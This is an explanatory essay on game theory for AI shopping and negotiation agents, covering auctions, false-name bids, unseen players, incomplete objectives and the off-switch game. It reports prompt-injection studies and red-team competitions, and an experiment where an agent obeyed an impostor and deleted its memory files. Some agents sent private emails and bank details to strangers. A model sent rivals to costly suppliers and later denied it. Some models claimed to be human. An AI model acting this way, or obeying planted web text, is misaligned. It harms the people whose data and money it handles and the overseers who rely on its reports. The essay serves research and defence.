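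The number of players can also change during play. Computer scientists call a system "open" if agents can join or leave while it is running. Suppose that an average of four buyers' agents an hour find the laptop listing independently, and that each stays for half an hour. After a while, the number present at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two. If the seller's agent waits 15 minutes before answering an offer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one new buyer will arrive. A buyer's threat to walk away is therefore weaker than in a closed market. A reputation for fair dealing may also be worth little if the agents who know of it have left.

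### How the number changes the best bid

An auction shows, in dollars, how an unknown number of rivals matters to a bidder. Suppose buyers' agents submit sealed bids for the laptop, the highest bid of at least $350 wins, and the winner pays its bid. Each buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $350 to $500, and one agent has the highest possible limit, $500. In equilibrium, each agent assumes that its own limit is the highest and bids what it then expects the highest rival limit to be. Against *n* rivals, the agent with the $500 limit bids 350 + 150 × *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars. The middle column gives the probability of each number of rivals if the average is two.

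| Rivals | Probability | Best bid if the agent knows the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | $350 |
| 1 | 27.1% | $425 |
| 2 | 27.1% | $450 |
| 3 | 18.0% | $462.50 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | $470 or more |

If the agent doesn't know the number of rivals, it should bid the probability-weighted average of the last column, about $435. (An agent with a lower limit would give more weight to the rows with few rivals, because it has a better chance of winning there.) If it were certain of exactly two rivals, it would bid $450. The average number of rivals is the same, but the uncertain agent bids less because going from two rivals to one lowers the best bid by $25, while going from two to three raises it by only $12.50.

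*Population Uncertainty in Contests* (Myerson and Wärneryd, 2006) found a similar effect in contests such as lobbying, where the losers do not get back what they spent. If at least one contestant is certain to take part, total spending is lower when the number of contestants is uncertain than when it is known and equal to the same average. In other games, uncertainty has the opposite effect. *Poisson–Cournot games* (De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues, 2023) studied firms that decide how much to produce without knowing how many competitors they have. When production costs little and the expected number of firms is at least three, the firms produce more than they would if they knew the number, and consumers gain. So there is no general rule that an agent should be bolder or more cautious when it doesn't know how many rivals it has.

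An auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own removes the problem, because no agent can then do better than to bid its true limit. Bidding lower could only lose it the laptop at a price it would have accepted, and bidding higher could only win it the laptop at a price above its limit. Since this holds for any number of rivals, the agent does not need to know how many there are, or even to have thought of them. This auction protects the agent much as escrow protected Bob, although a seller who enters bids under a false name can still push up the price.

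### A player left out of the picture

In *Games with Incomplete Awareness*, Feinberg (2005) extended the theory of unawareness from overlooked actions to overlooked players. *Games with Unawareness* illustrates this by adding a third person, Carol, to the story of the baker and the café owner. Carol works for the baker, lives near the roadworks, and gets a payoff of 1 for texting her employer about them. The café owner, who has never heard of Carol, says nothing and expects the baker to attempt the delivery on Monday. Carol texts the baker, who delivers on Tuesday at the full price. The owner reasoned correctly about the baker, but he loses 2, the result he had kept quiet to avoid, because he did not know that anyone else could tell her.

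Feinberg requires the payoffs in a player's picture of the game to be consistent with some action by each player the picture leaves out. So in the café owner's picture, Carol is in effect a player who never texts. The omitted player's action may depend on what the visible players do, so its behavior can look like a fixed rule of the market. For instance, a buyer's agent may learn that sellers tend to raise their prices after it visits a certain website, and never consider whether someone is passing on information.

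Suppose that the buyer's agent expects to pay $425 for the laptop, halfway between the two sides' limits. A comparison service offers to help if the agent reveals its $500 limit. A neutral service will use the information to save it $20. But if the seller secretly runs the service, the seller's agent will learn the limit and hold out for $500, which costs the buyer $75. Let *s* be the probability of a secret link. Revealing the limit is then worth

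20(1 − *s*) − 75*s* = 20 − 95*s* dollars

on average, so it pays only if *s* is below 20/95, or about 21 percent. At 10 percent, the agent gains $10.50 on average, and at 30 percent it loses $8.50. The agent can also work out what it would pay to learn who owns the service. At 10 percent, a reliable answer is worth up to $7.50, because it would prevent a $75 loss one time in ten.

An agent that has not thought of a secret link never makes this calculation. It sees a certain gain of $20 and no reason to pay for a check. If the seller then refuses to go below $500, the agent may conclude that this seller is stubborn and use the same service next time. Its principal could forbid it to reveal price limits to anyone. This would cost $20 whenever the service is neutral, but it would protect the agent from interested parties that neither of them has thought of.

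### Planted text on web pages

Other unseen players never contact the agent but leave text where it will read it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as an attack in which a third party misleads a model by placing malicious instructions in the material it processes. The attack is possible because the model receives its principal's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between them. The writer of a page about laptops may have chosen some of the words for their effect on agents, but a shopping agent may treat the page only as a source of facts about batteries and prices.

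Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for such text in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only instructions that contained one of those phrases.

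The people who wrote these instructions had quite different aims. Site operators planted 81 percent of them. Another 18 percent were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job postings, and the rest were in comments and other contributions from users. Khodayari and colleagues added cases from two other search services and counted about 4,000 instructions meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 meant to expose AI visitors and 1,500 meant to improve or damage a reputation. Google found a similar mixture in its scan of Common Crawl, including many pranks and only a few crude attempts at data theft, but malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that by July the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency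 payments. An unseen player is not necessarily an enemy, since many of these site owners only want agents to leave them alone.

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. The smaller models complied with it in up to 8 percent of trials when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure, which helps to show what each piece of text is for.

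Determined attackers can do more to mislead an agent than the average website can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered shopping and other everyday tools, programming, and the use of a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 3 percent of attempts succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

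Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because the attackers could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But real attackers can try repeatedly, and at least one attack succeeded even against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The models date from 2025, and later ones may resist better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

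Neither study establishes that the models had overlooked a player, because a success rate measures what a model did and not whom it took to be behind the text. The model may never have considered who wrote the instruction, may have mistaken the instruction for its principal's, or may have noticed that something was wrong and complied anyway. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports an informal test of this last kind. Howard and his collaborators gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz that contained an extra problem, invisible on the page, and asked for worked answers. Both assistants recognised that the document was peculiar, and both solved the hidden problem. This is weak evidence of a failure, since the same people had hidden the problem and requested the answers, and solving it did no harm. But it suggests that noticing odd text may not be enough, and that an agent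 also has to check whether the writer has any right to give it instructions.

In the competition's reruns, attacks worked on 30 percent of tries against a version of the model Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers, and on 35 percent against a version that does not. If the only problem were a failure to think of the attacker, reasoning should have helped much more. More capable models were not reliably safer either, and the developer's training seemed to matter more. Part of the cause may therefore lie in how models learn to follow instructions, rather than in how they represent the players. Calling such a model "unaware of the attacker" describes its behaviour and may not describe anything inside it.

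Testing a defence as if the attacker were a fixed part of the environment is a mistake, because an attacker reacts to the defence. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to their target have beaten defences that had earlier stopped every attack in tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, rather than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. A filter that recognises phrases from past attacks is of limited use against someone who can write a new story. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has also compared prompt injection to scams and said that it is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

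### What makes something a player

An agent that reads a web page needs a way to tell whether the page is a fixed part of its environment or another player's move. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

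Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, gets where it meant to go 75 percent of the time, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore wins the cheese 70 percent of the time, and going left only 30 percent. If experimenters reverse the cheese's odds and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts to go left.

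A second experiment checks the reason for the change. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to news about the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are agents' decisions and which are the goals behind them. They prove that the algorithm is correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change.

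The test works rather well for planted text. If shopping agents stopped obeying hidden instructions, whoever plants them would have to rewrite them or give up, while the writer of an honest battery specification would leave it unchanged. The text itself does not adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same problem with a thermostat, which will not change its behaviour if someone converts the heater into a cooler. They count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, the page alone is not a player, though it may be one when taken together with its author.

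Consistent with their treatment of thermostats, Kenton and colleagues would not generally count a trained AI policy as an agent once training has ended, because its behaviour is then fixed. This makes sense for a simple game-playing program but is less convincing for a language model, which can still change its plan after training when someone tells it that circumstances have changed.

The algorithm also merges agents that share a goal. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot both work towards what the human wants, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as an error. Merging might be right for the comparison service, since a service that pursues only the seller's interests is for most purposes the same player as the seller. But it would be wrong for a principal and a loyal AI agent who know different things.

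A more troubling error concerns indirect influence. Suppose a website's choices directly affect only the sellers' profits, and the sellers pay the website because they expect it to favour those who pay. The website benefits from its general policy, but no single choice brings it any money. Kenton and colleagues show that their algorithm can classify such an agent's decisions as chance events, which would make the website part of the environment rather than a player.

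*Measuring Goal-Directedness (2024)* objects that the test can find an agent in one diagram of a system and none in another diagram of essentially the same system, depending on whether the modeller included separate variables for the rules that govern it. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness by degree instead. This seems sensible for a market in which some pages come from careful attackers, some from automatic marketing software and some from no particular author.

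Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller omits a real decision, the algorithm may label the effects of that decision as decisions. The test can therefore establish whether something on a list is a player, but it can't find players missing from the list. Ordinary buyers can still run a crude version of the test. If two buyers with different limits ask the comparison service about the same laptop and get different prices, someone may be using their limits against them. But they will only compare prices if they already suspect the service.

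## Players mistaken for someone else

An agent can know about every player and still be wrong about one player's identity, aims or abilities. For example, a buyer might use a comparison service without knowing that it works for the seller. Often the only evidence that could correct such a mistake is a name on a screen, which anyone can copy.

### Strangers who give orders

An agent does a great deal on its principal's instructions, so a stranger who passes for the principal gains a lot. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

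One researcher kept asking an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again. Ash detected the impersonation from the Discord user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and judged by name and tone. It accepted the impostor as its owner and, on request, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. The researcher could also rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

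Ash had caught the same impostor minutes or hours before, but it did not apply that suspicion in the new channel. A display name is almost worthless as evidence of identity, because an impostor is as likely to show it as the owner is. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that have no such ID.

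Several of the other failures probably happened because the agents were willing to serve anyone, although they look like cases of mistaken identity. Two agents, Mira and Doug, ran commands and transferred files for people who were not their owner, as long as the requests did not look harmful. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. A fourth agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from one of its owner's emails, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number and the bank details still in it. A better way to recognise the owner would have stopped the false Chris, but it would not have helped an agent willing to serve anyone. Such an agent needs a rule about who may ask for what.

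The experiment gives no failure rates because the researchers were looking for individual counterexamples. The agents also had unusually wide permissions and a buggy installation. They resisted some attacks, and in one case an agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it.

A rival can also pose as a helpful colleague. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude Opus 4.6, competing in a simulated vending machine market, deliberately sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. An agent that remembers it is dealing with a competitor should give such a tip little weight, however friendly the message.

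### One bidder, several names

A player that appears under several names makes the others miscount the players. In the sealed-bid auction described earlier, an agent with a $500 limit bids $425 against one rival and $462.50 against three. If the agent has one real rival and the seller invents two more, an agent that believes they are real bids $37.50 too much.

Buyers can use the same trick. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, define false-name bids as bids that one bidder submits under several identifiers, such as different email addresses. When only one laptop is for sale and the winner pays the second-highest bid, a buyer gains nothing from a second name, because the extra bid can only raise the price. But false names can help a buyer when the seller offers several items together.

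The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction is the standard extension of the second-price auction to several items. Bidders can bid on single items or on bundles, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of winning bids. Each winner pays the value the other bidders lose because it takes part, which is the total they would have got without it minus the total they get with it. If every bidder has exactly one name, no bidder can do better than by bidding its true values.

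Suppose a seller offers a laptop and a docking station. One buyer's agent values each at $400, so the pair is worth $800 to it. Its only rival would pay $500 for the pair and nothing for either item alone. (The numbers are those of an example in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, multiplied by 100.)

- Under one name, the agent wins both items and pays $500, because the rival would have got $500 worth of goods without it.
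- Under two names, it bids $400 for the laptop as one bidder and $400 for the dock as another. Without the first name, the best allocation would give the rival $500. With it, the only other winner is the second name, which gets $400. The first name therefore pays $100, and so does the second, for a total of $200.

Using a second name has cost the seller $300. The agent can do even better by bidding $500 under each name, since it then pays 500 − 500 = 0 dollars for each item. This would work even if the agent valued the pair at only $100, so the items can go to the player who values them least.

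False names can also make the agent pay more. Suppose the rival instead wants only one item and would pay $300 for either. Under one name, our agent still wins both items and pays $300. Under two names, each name keeps the rival from getting an item, so each pays $300, for a total of $600. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves more generally that a bidder can't gain from false names in a VCG auction if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, which means that an extra item is never worth more to them when they already have others. The first rival's valuation violated this condition because the dock was worthless to it without the laptop but valuable with it.

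*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) analyses bidders who are unsure of one another's values. For them, splitting a bid across false names is a gamble that may raise or lower what they pay, so a would-be cheat has to know something about its rivals. This gives a seller some protection, but little if the cheat can watch many auctions first.

An auctioneer could choose rules under which no bidder gains by using false names, but Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such auction for several items can guarantee that the goods always go to those who value them most. Later work, cited in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, found that under reasonable conditions the worst-case value of the allocation is at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible value when there are *m* items, which is two thirds for two items and less than a fifth for ten. In *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*,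 Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) conclude that the most promising approach is to combine such rules with other techniques, but they note that organisations seeking many users avoid anything that discourages people from joining.

AI agents may make false names easier to keep up, because one program can bid, chat and negotiate under a hundred names without tiring or mixing them up. Opening the accounts may still be a bottleneck. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed considerable human help to set up their email, though they occasionally solved problems of this kind alone. Several players can also be mistaken for one. A dozen agents that write in the same style may look like one player using a dozen names, when they are copies of one model acting for a dozen different principals.

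### A stronger bargainer than expected

A buyer's agent may know who is selling and still misjudge how well the seller's agent bargains. Suppose, as before, that the seller is flexible with probability 0.6 and would accept $350, and otherwise is firm and wants $450. The seller's agent refuses a first offer of $350, and the buyer's agent has one offer left. If the buyer's agent thinks that only one in five flexible sellers' agents would refuse a first offer, the refusal lowers its probability that the seller is flexible from 60 percent to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.4), or 23 percent, so it offers $450 and gains $50.

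But suppose the seller's agent is a skilled bargainer that always refuses a first offer. The buyer then learns nothing about the seller from the refusal, and the probability that the seller is flexible is still 60 percent. Repeating the offer of $350 would be worth $90 on average, so mistaking a skilled bargainer for an ordinary one costs the buyer $40.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how much an agent's quality matters when people trade real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without going back to the employees for approval.

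Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, though the participants did not know which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. (One of them had bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.)

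To separate the agents' skill from the quality of the goods, Anthropic compared prices across markets for the 161 items that sold at least twice. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more for an item as the seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and for $38 through Haiku. Participants also closed about two more deals when they had Opus.

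The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. By then they had seen the results of all four markets, but not which model had represented them. An average close to 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Still, a difference of two or three dollars on second-hand goods is hard to notice in a single sale, even if it adds up over many.

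Telling an agent to bargain harder did not help much either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Project Deal was a pilot whose volunteers were coworkers at the company that makes the models. The market was not especially competitive, and only 52 of the 69 volunteers finished the survey. The deals were also not random, so the price differences may be too large if Opus was better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling. The results are good evidence that a weaker agent can cost its principal money without the principal noticing. They do not establish that Haiku believed Opus was its equal, because they concern prices and people's opinions rather than what the agents believed about each other.

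### Humans, machines and copies

Agents sometimes misrepresent themselves without any plan to deceive. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one of the agents apologised for a delay and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human on the internet. In an earlier experiment, a version of Claude that ran a small shop for Anthropic claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The buyer of Robb's keyboard had no reason to ask for proof that he was dealing with a person.

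Models are also unreliable at identifying themselves. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a vendor's collection of test results, covers 48 models that answered questions about their identity in ten languages. Of 50,700 answers, 84.5 percent were correct, and 8.2 percent named a different company's model. So if a buyer's agent asks the seller's agent whether they are copies of the same model, the answer may be wrong even if the seller's agent does not intend to deceive.

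An agent's belief about whom it is facing matters if it changes how the agent behaves. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two models receive 10 points each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. Each contributed point therefore brings 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2. If both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points, but in the Nash equilibrium neither contributes and each keeps 10.

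The opponent's identity does not change these payoffs. It can only change what a player expects the opponent to do. Contributing pays if each point a player gives goes along with more than a quarter of a point from the other side, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A model that faces its own copy might reasonably expect the copy to choose as it does and contribute everything. (Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should count a matching choice that it does not cause.)

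Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. They told some models to prioritise the common good and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules. Each combination ran for 100 games. A second experiment reworded the instructions, dropped the reminder each round of who the opponent was, and did not ask the models for their reasoning. For games in which both players had the same instruction, the table gives the change in average contribution, in points per round, when a model was told it was playing itself rather than another AI agent.

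| Model | Common good, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Own payoff, first experiment | Own payoff, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, the models with the cooperative instruction gave less when they thought they were facing themselves, and those with the selfish instruction gave more. Neither the equilibrium nor the argument about copies predicts this pattern. In the second experiment, most of the effects nearly disappeared, and some changed direction. Long and Teplica changed three things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered. The reminders may have mattered. In a few dozen of the first experiment's 18,000 rounds, Sonnet 4 commented that "the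 human" had repeated the rules, and sometimes wondered why.

A third experiment used groups of four real copies with identical instructions. Sonnet 4 with the cooperative instruction gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, the opposite of its response in the first two experiments. Llama 4 with the selfish instruction gave less. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. These are older models in a toy game, and none of them was told that it faced a human. The results suggest that telling a model who it is playing can change its behaviour considerably, in a direction that is hard to predict.

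### Spotting a saboteur

Agents that meet repeatedly can judge each other by behaviour instead of names. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied whether this protects them from a counterparty with a hidden aim. Five agents negotiated over a project with five open issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and the talks failed if the agents had not reached one after 15 rounds. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail but had to sound like an honest negotiator. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, and Sarker and colleagues repeated this series ten times under each condition.

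After every game, each agent rated its trust in the others from 0 to 1 and carried those scores into the next game. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores. The model could report good and bad behaviour for a formula to convert into a score, fill in a fixed questionnaire, or use its own criteria. They focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast because the other models either reached agreement almost every time anyway or often accepted deals worse than no deal.

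The agents were good at finding the saboteur. In the main setting, where the honest side had two hard bargainers and two agents that were more flexible, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Without them, the rate was 47 percent for Gemini and 41.5 percent for Grok. Every game had at least eight possible deals that all four honest agents could have accepted.

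The problem was how the agents voted. Since the saboteur will vote against any good deal, such a deal needs the votes of all four honest agents. In around 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores, and in up to 48 percent of Grok's, a proposal acceptable to every honest agent failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it realised in only 0.8 percent of cases that this made its own vote decisive. Some agents wrongly concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did. Others held out for better terms, which can make sense early in a game but is risky when the saboteur's vote is already lost.

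Advice on how to use the trust scores in proposals and votes helped Grok. In a second setting, with only one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 45.5 percent without scores to 68.5 percent with scores and advice. To test whether the advice helped only by improving the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok scores it had formed without advice and then added the advice. Agreement was 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than with the same kind of scores alone. Advice brought no comparable gain when every score was fixed at 0.5 and so carried no information. Grok therefore needed both scores that identified the saboteur and advice on how to act on them.

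Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but benefited less. In the main setting, none of the methods significantly changed Gemini's agreement rate, and it ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74 to 94 percent of the votes in which a single honest holdout blocked a deal. A better detector of hostile players would not help such an agent much.

The experiment had only one saboteur, and it kept the same name for all 20 games. In an open market, a saboteur with a bad reputation could come back under a new name, and the others would have to start again from a score of 0.5.

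## Payoffs that are unspecified or misperceived

The saboteur and the honest negotiators all knew which results they wanted, but an agent that shops for somebody else may not. Suppose the seller of the laptop offers free delivery if the buyer's agent reveals its principal's home address. The principal may have a firm opinion that the agent does not know, she may never have considered the question and so left it out of her instructions, or she may be unable to decide whether the saving is worth the loss of privacy. The agent may also know her wishes perfectly but misjudge the seller's payoffs, for example by assuming that delivery costs the seller more than it does.

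Asking the principal can bring out an opinion she already holds. It helps less if she has no opinion, and it doesn't help the agent learn about the seller.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI agent's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, and economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can almost never write one. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The table applies some of the usual reasons contracts are incomplete to the laptop.

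| Why contracts have gaps | The same gap in an agent's instructions |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The principal never imagined that a seller would ask for her address |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | Writing down her views on batteries and warranties would take longer than buying the laptop herself |
| Nobody can check whether a party has kept some terms | She wants a machine that feels solid, which the agent cannot tell from a listing |
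| The parties expect to renegotiate | She expects to correct the agent as it goes along |

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) adds that a prompt also loses the alternatives that the user considered and rejected.

People cope with these gaps because a contract between people includes more than its written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human mover walks around the vase, although her contract does not mention vases either. She knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her reputation or feel ashamed. Care for the vase would also be an implied term of her contract under law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will need a similar ability to consult norms outside their instructions.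 A fixed list of values would not be enough, since nobody minds a broken vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

Today's language models have read far more about contracts and accidental damage than any mover has, so ignorance of implied terms is probably a smaller problem than it was in 2018. But agents still have to apply the terms they know. Most human assistants would have checked with Robb before inviting a stranger to his home, and few would have bought their employer a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

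More detailed instructions can also backfire. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward high test scores, because the reward draws teachers' effort away from teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, a principal who stresses that every dollar counts may get a cheaper laptop with a worse battery.

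### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes how much harm such omissions can do. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that a human values, but the agent's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. Increasing any attribute makes the human better off but uses up a shared resource, so eventually the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent keeps improving its objective as far as it can, and nobody corrects it.

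If the agent eventually settles on some state of the world, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource for an attribute in its objective, so it would not have settled.

This may not leave the human worse off overall, because the gains might outweigh the losses. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that her final welfare falls below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, and if moving the world very far in any direction is either impossible or bad for her. The second condition holds, for instance, when an increase in any attribute matters less to her the more of it she already has.

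Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these two start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, so welfare is 18.8, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards its objective, welfare rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being have reached zero. The objective rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1, so to the designers the system seems to keep improving.

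An agent that picks one laptop from ten listings searches too little to do much damage this way. But sellers also search, and if they learn that buyers' agents compare only prices and processors, they have a reason to save money on batteries. Batteries may then get worse even though no agent intended that.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the idea that an incomplete objective becomes more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information, while a sufficiently limited agent can improve on the present with an incomplete objective. An objective that names every attribute can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction,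 and which has accurate data on both. With some ways of weighing the two, its best plan is to give up satisfaction completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute omitted from its objective exactly as it was. Any gain on the objective is then a real gain, but someone has to protect a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. The second is for the human to keep replacing the objective, each time with the attributes that matter most to her at the time. This requires an agent that lets her step in, and it works if the agent also wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she does so.

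### When an agent has reason to ask

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The buyer's agent faces the same choice when the seller asks for the address. Suppose that revealing it is worth +10 if the principal does not mind and −20 if she does, and that the probability that she does not mind is 0.6.

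- If the agent reveals the address, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- If it declines, the result is worth 0.
- If it asks, and the principal knows her own mind, she agrees when the result is good and refuses when it is bad. This is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the agent thinks a good and a bad result are both possible. The advantage shrinks as the agent grows more confident. If the probability of a good result were 0.99, acting would be worth 9.7 and asking 9.9.

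An agent whose model leaves out the −20 expects +10 whether it acts or asks, since it is sure that the principal will agree. If asking takes even a little time, or if she might refuse by mistake, acting looks better. In fact, acting loses 2 on average, while asking would have gained 6.

Human error widens the difference between the two agents. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models error with Harsanyi's method, by letting chance decide whether the human is rational or chooses the opposite of what is good for her. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*. The agent that knows about the −20 should therefore ask unless she is wrong more than 43 percent of the time, while the agent that omits it should stop asking as soon as *e* is above zero.

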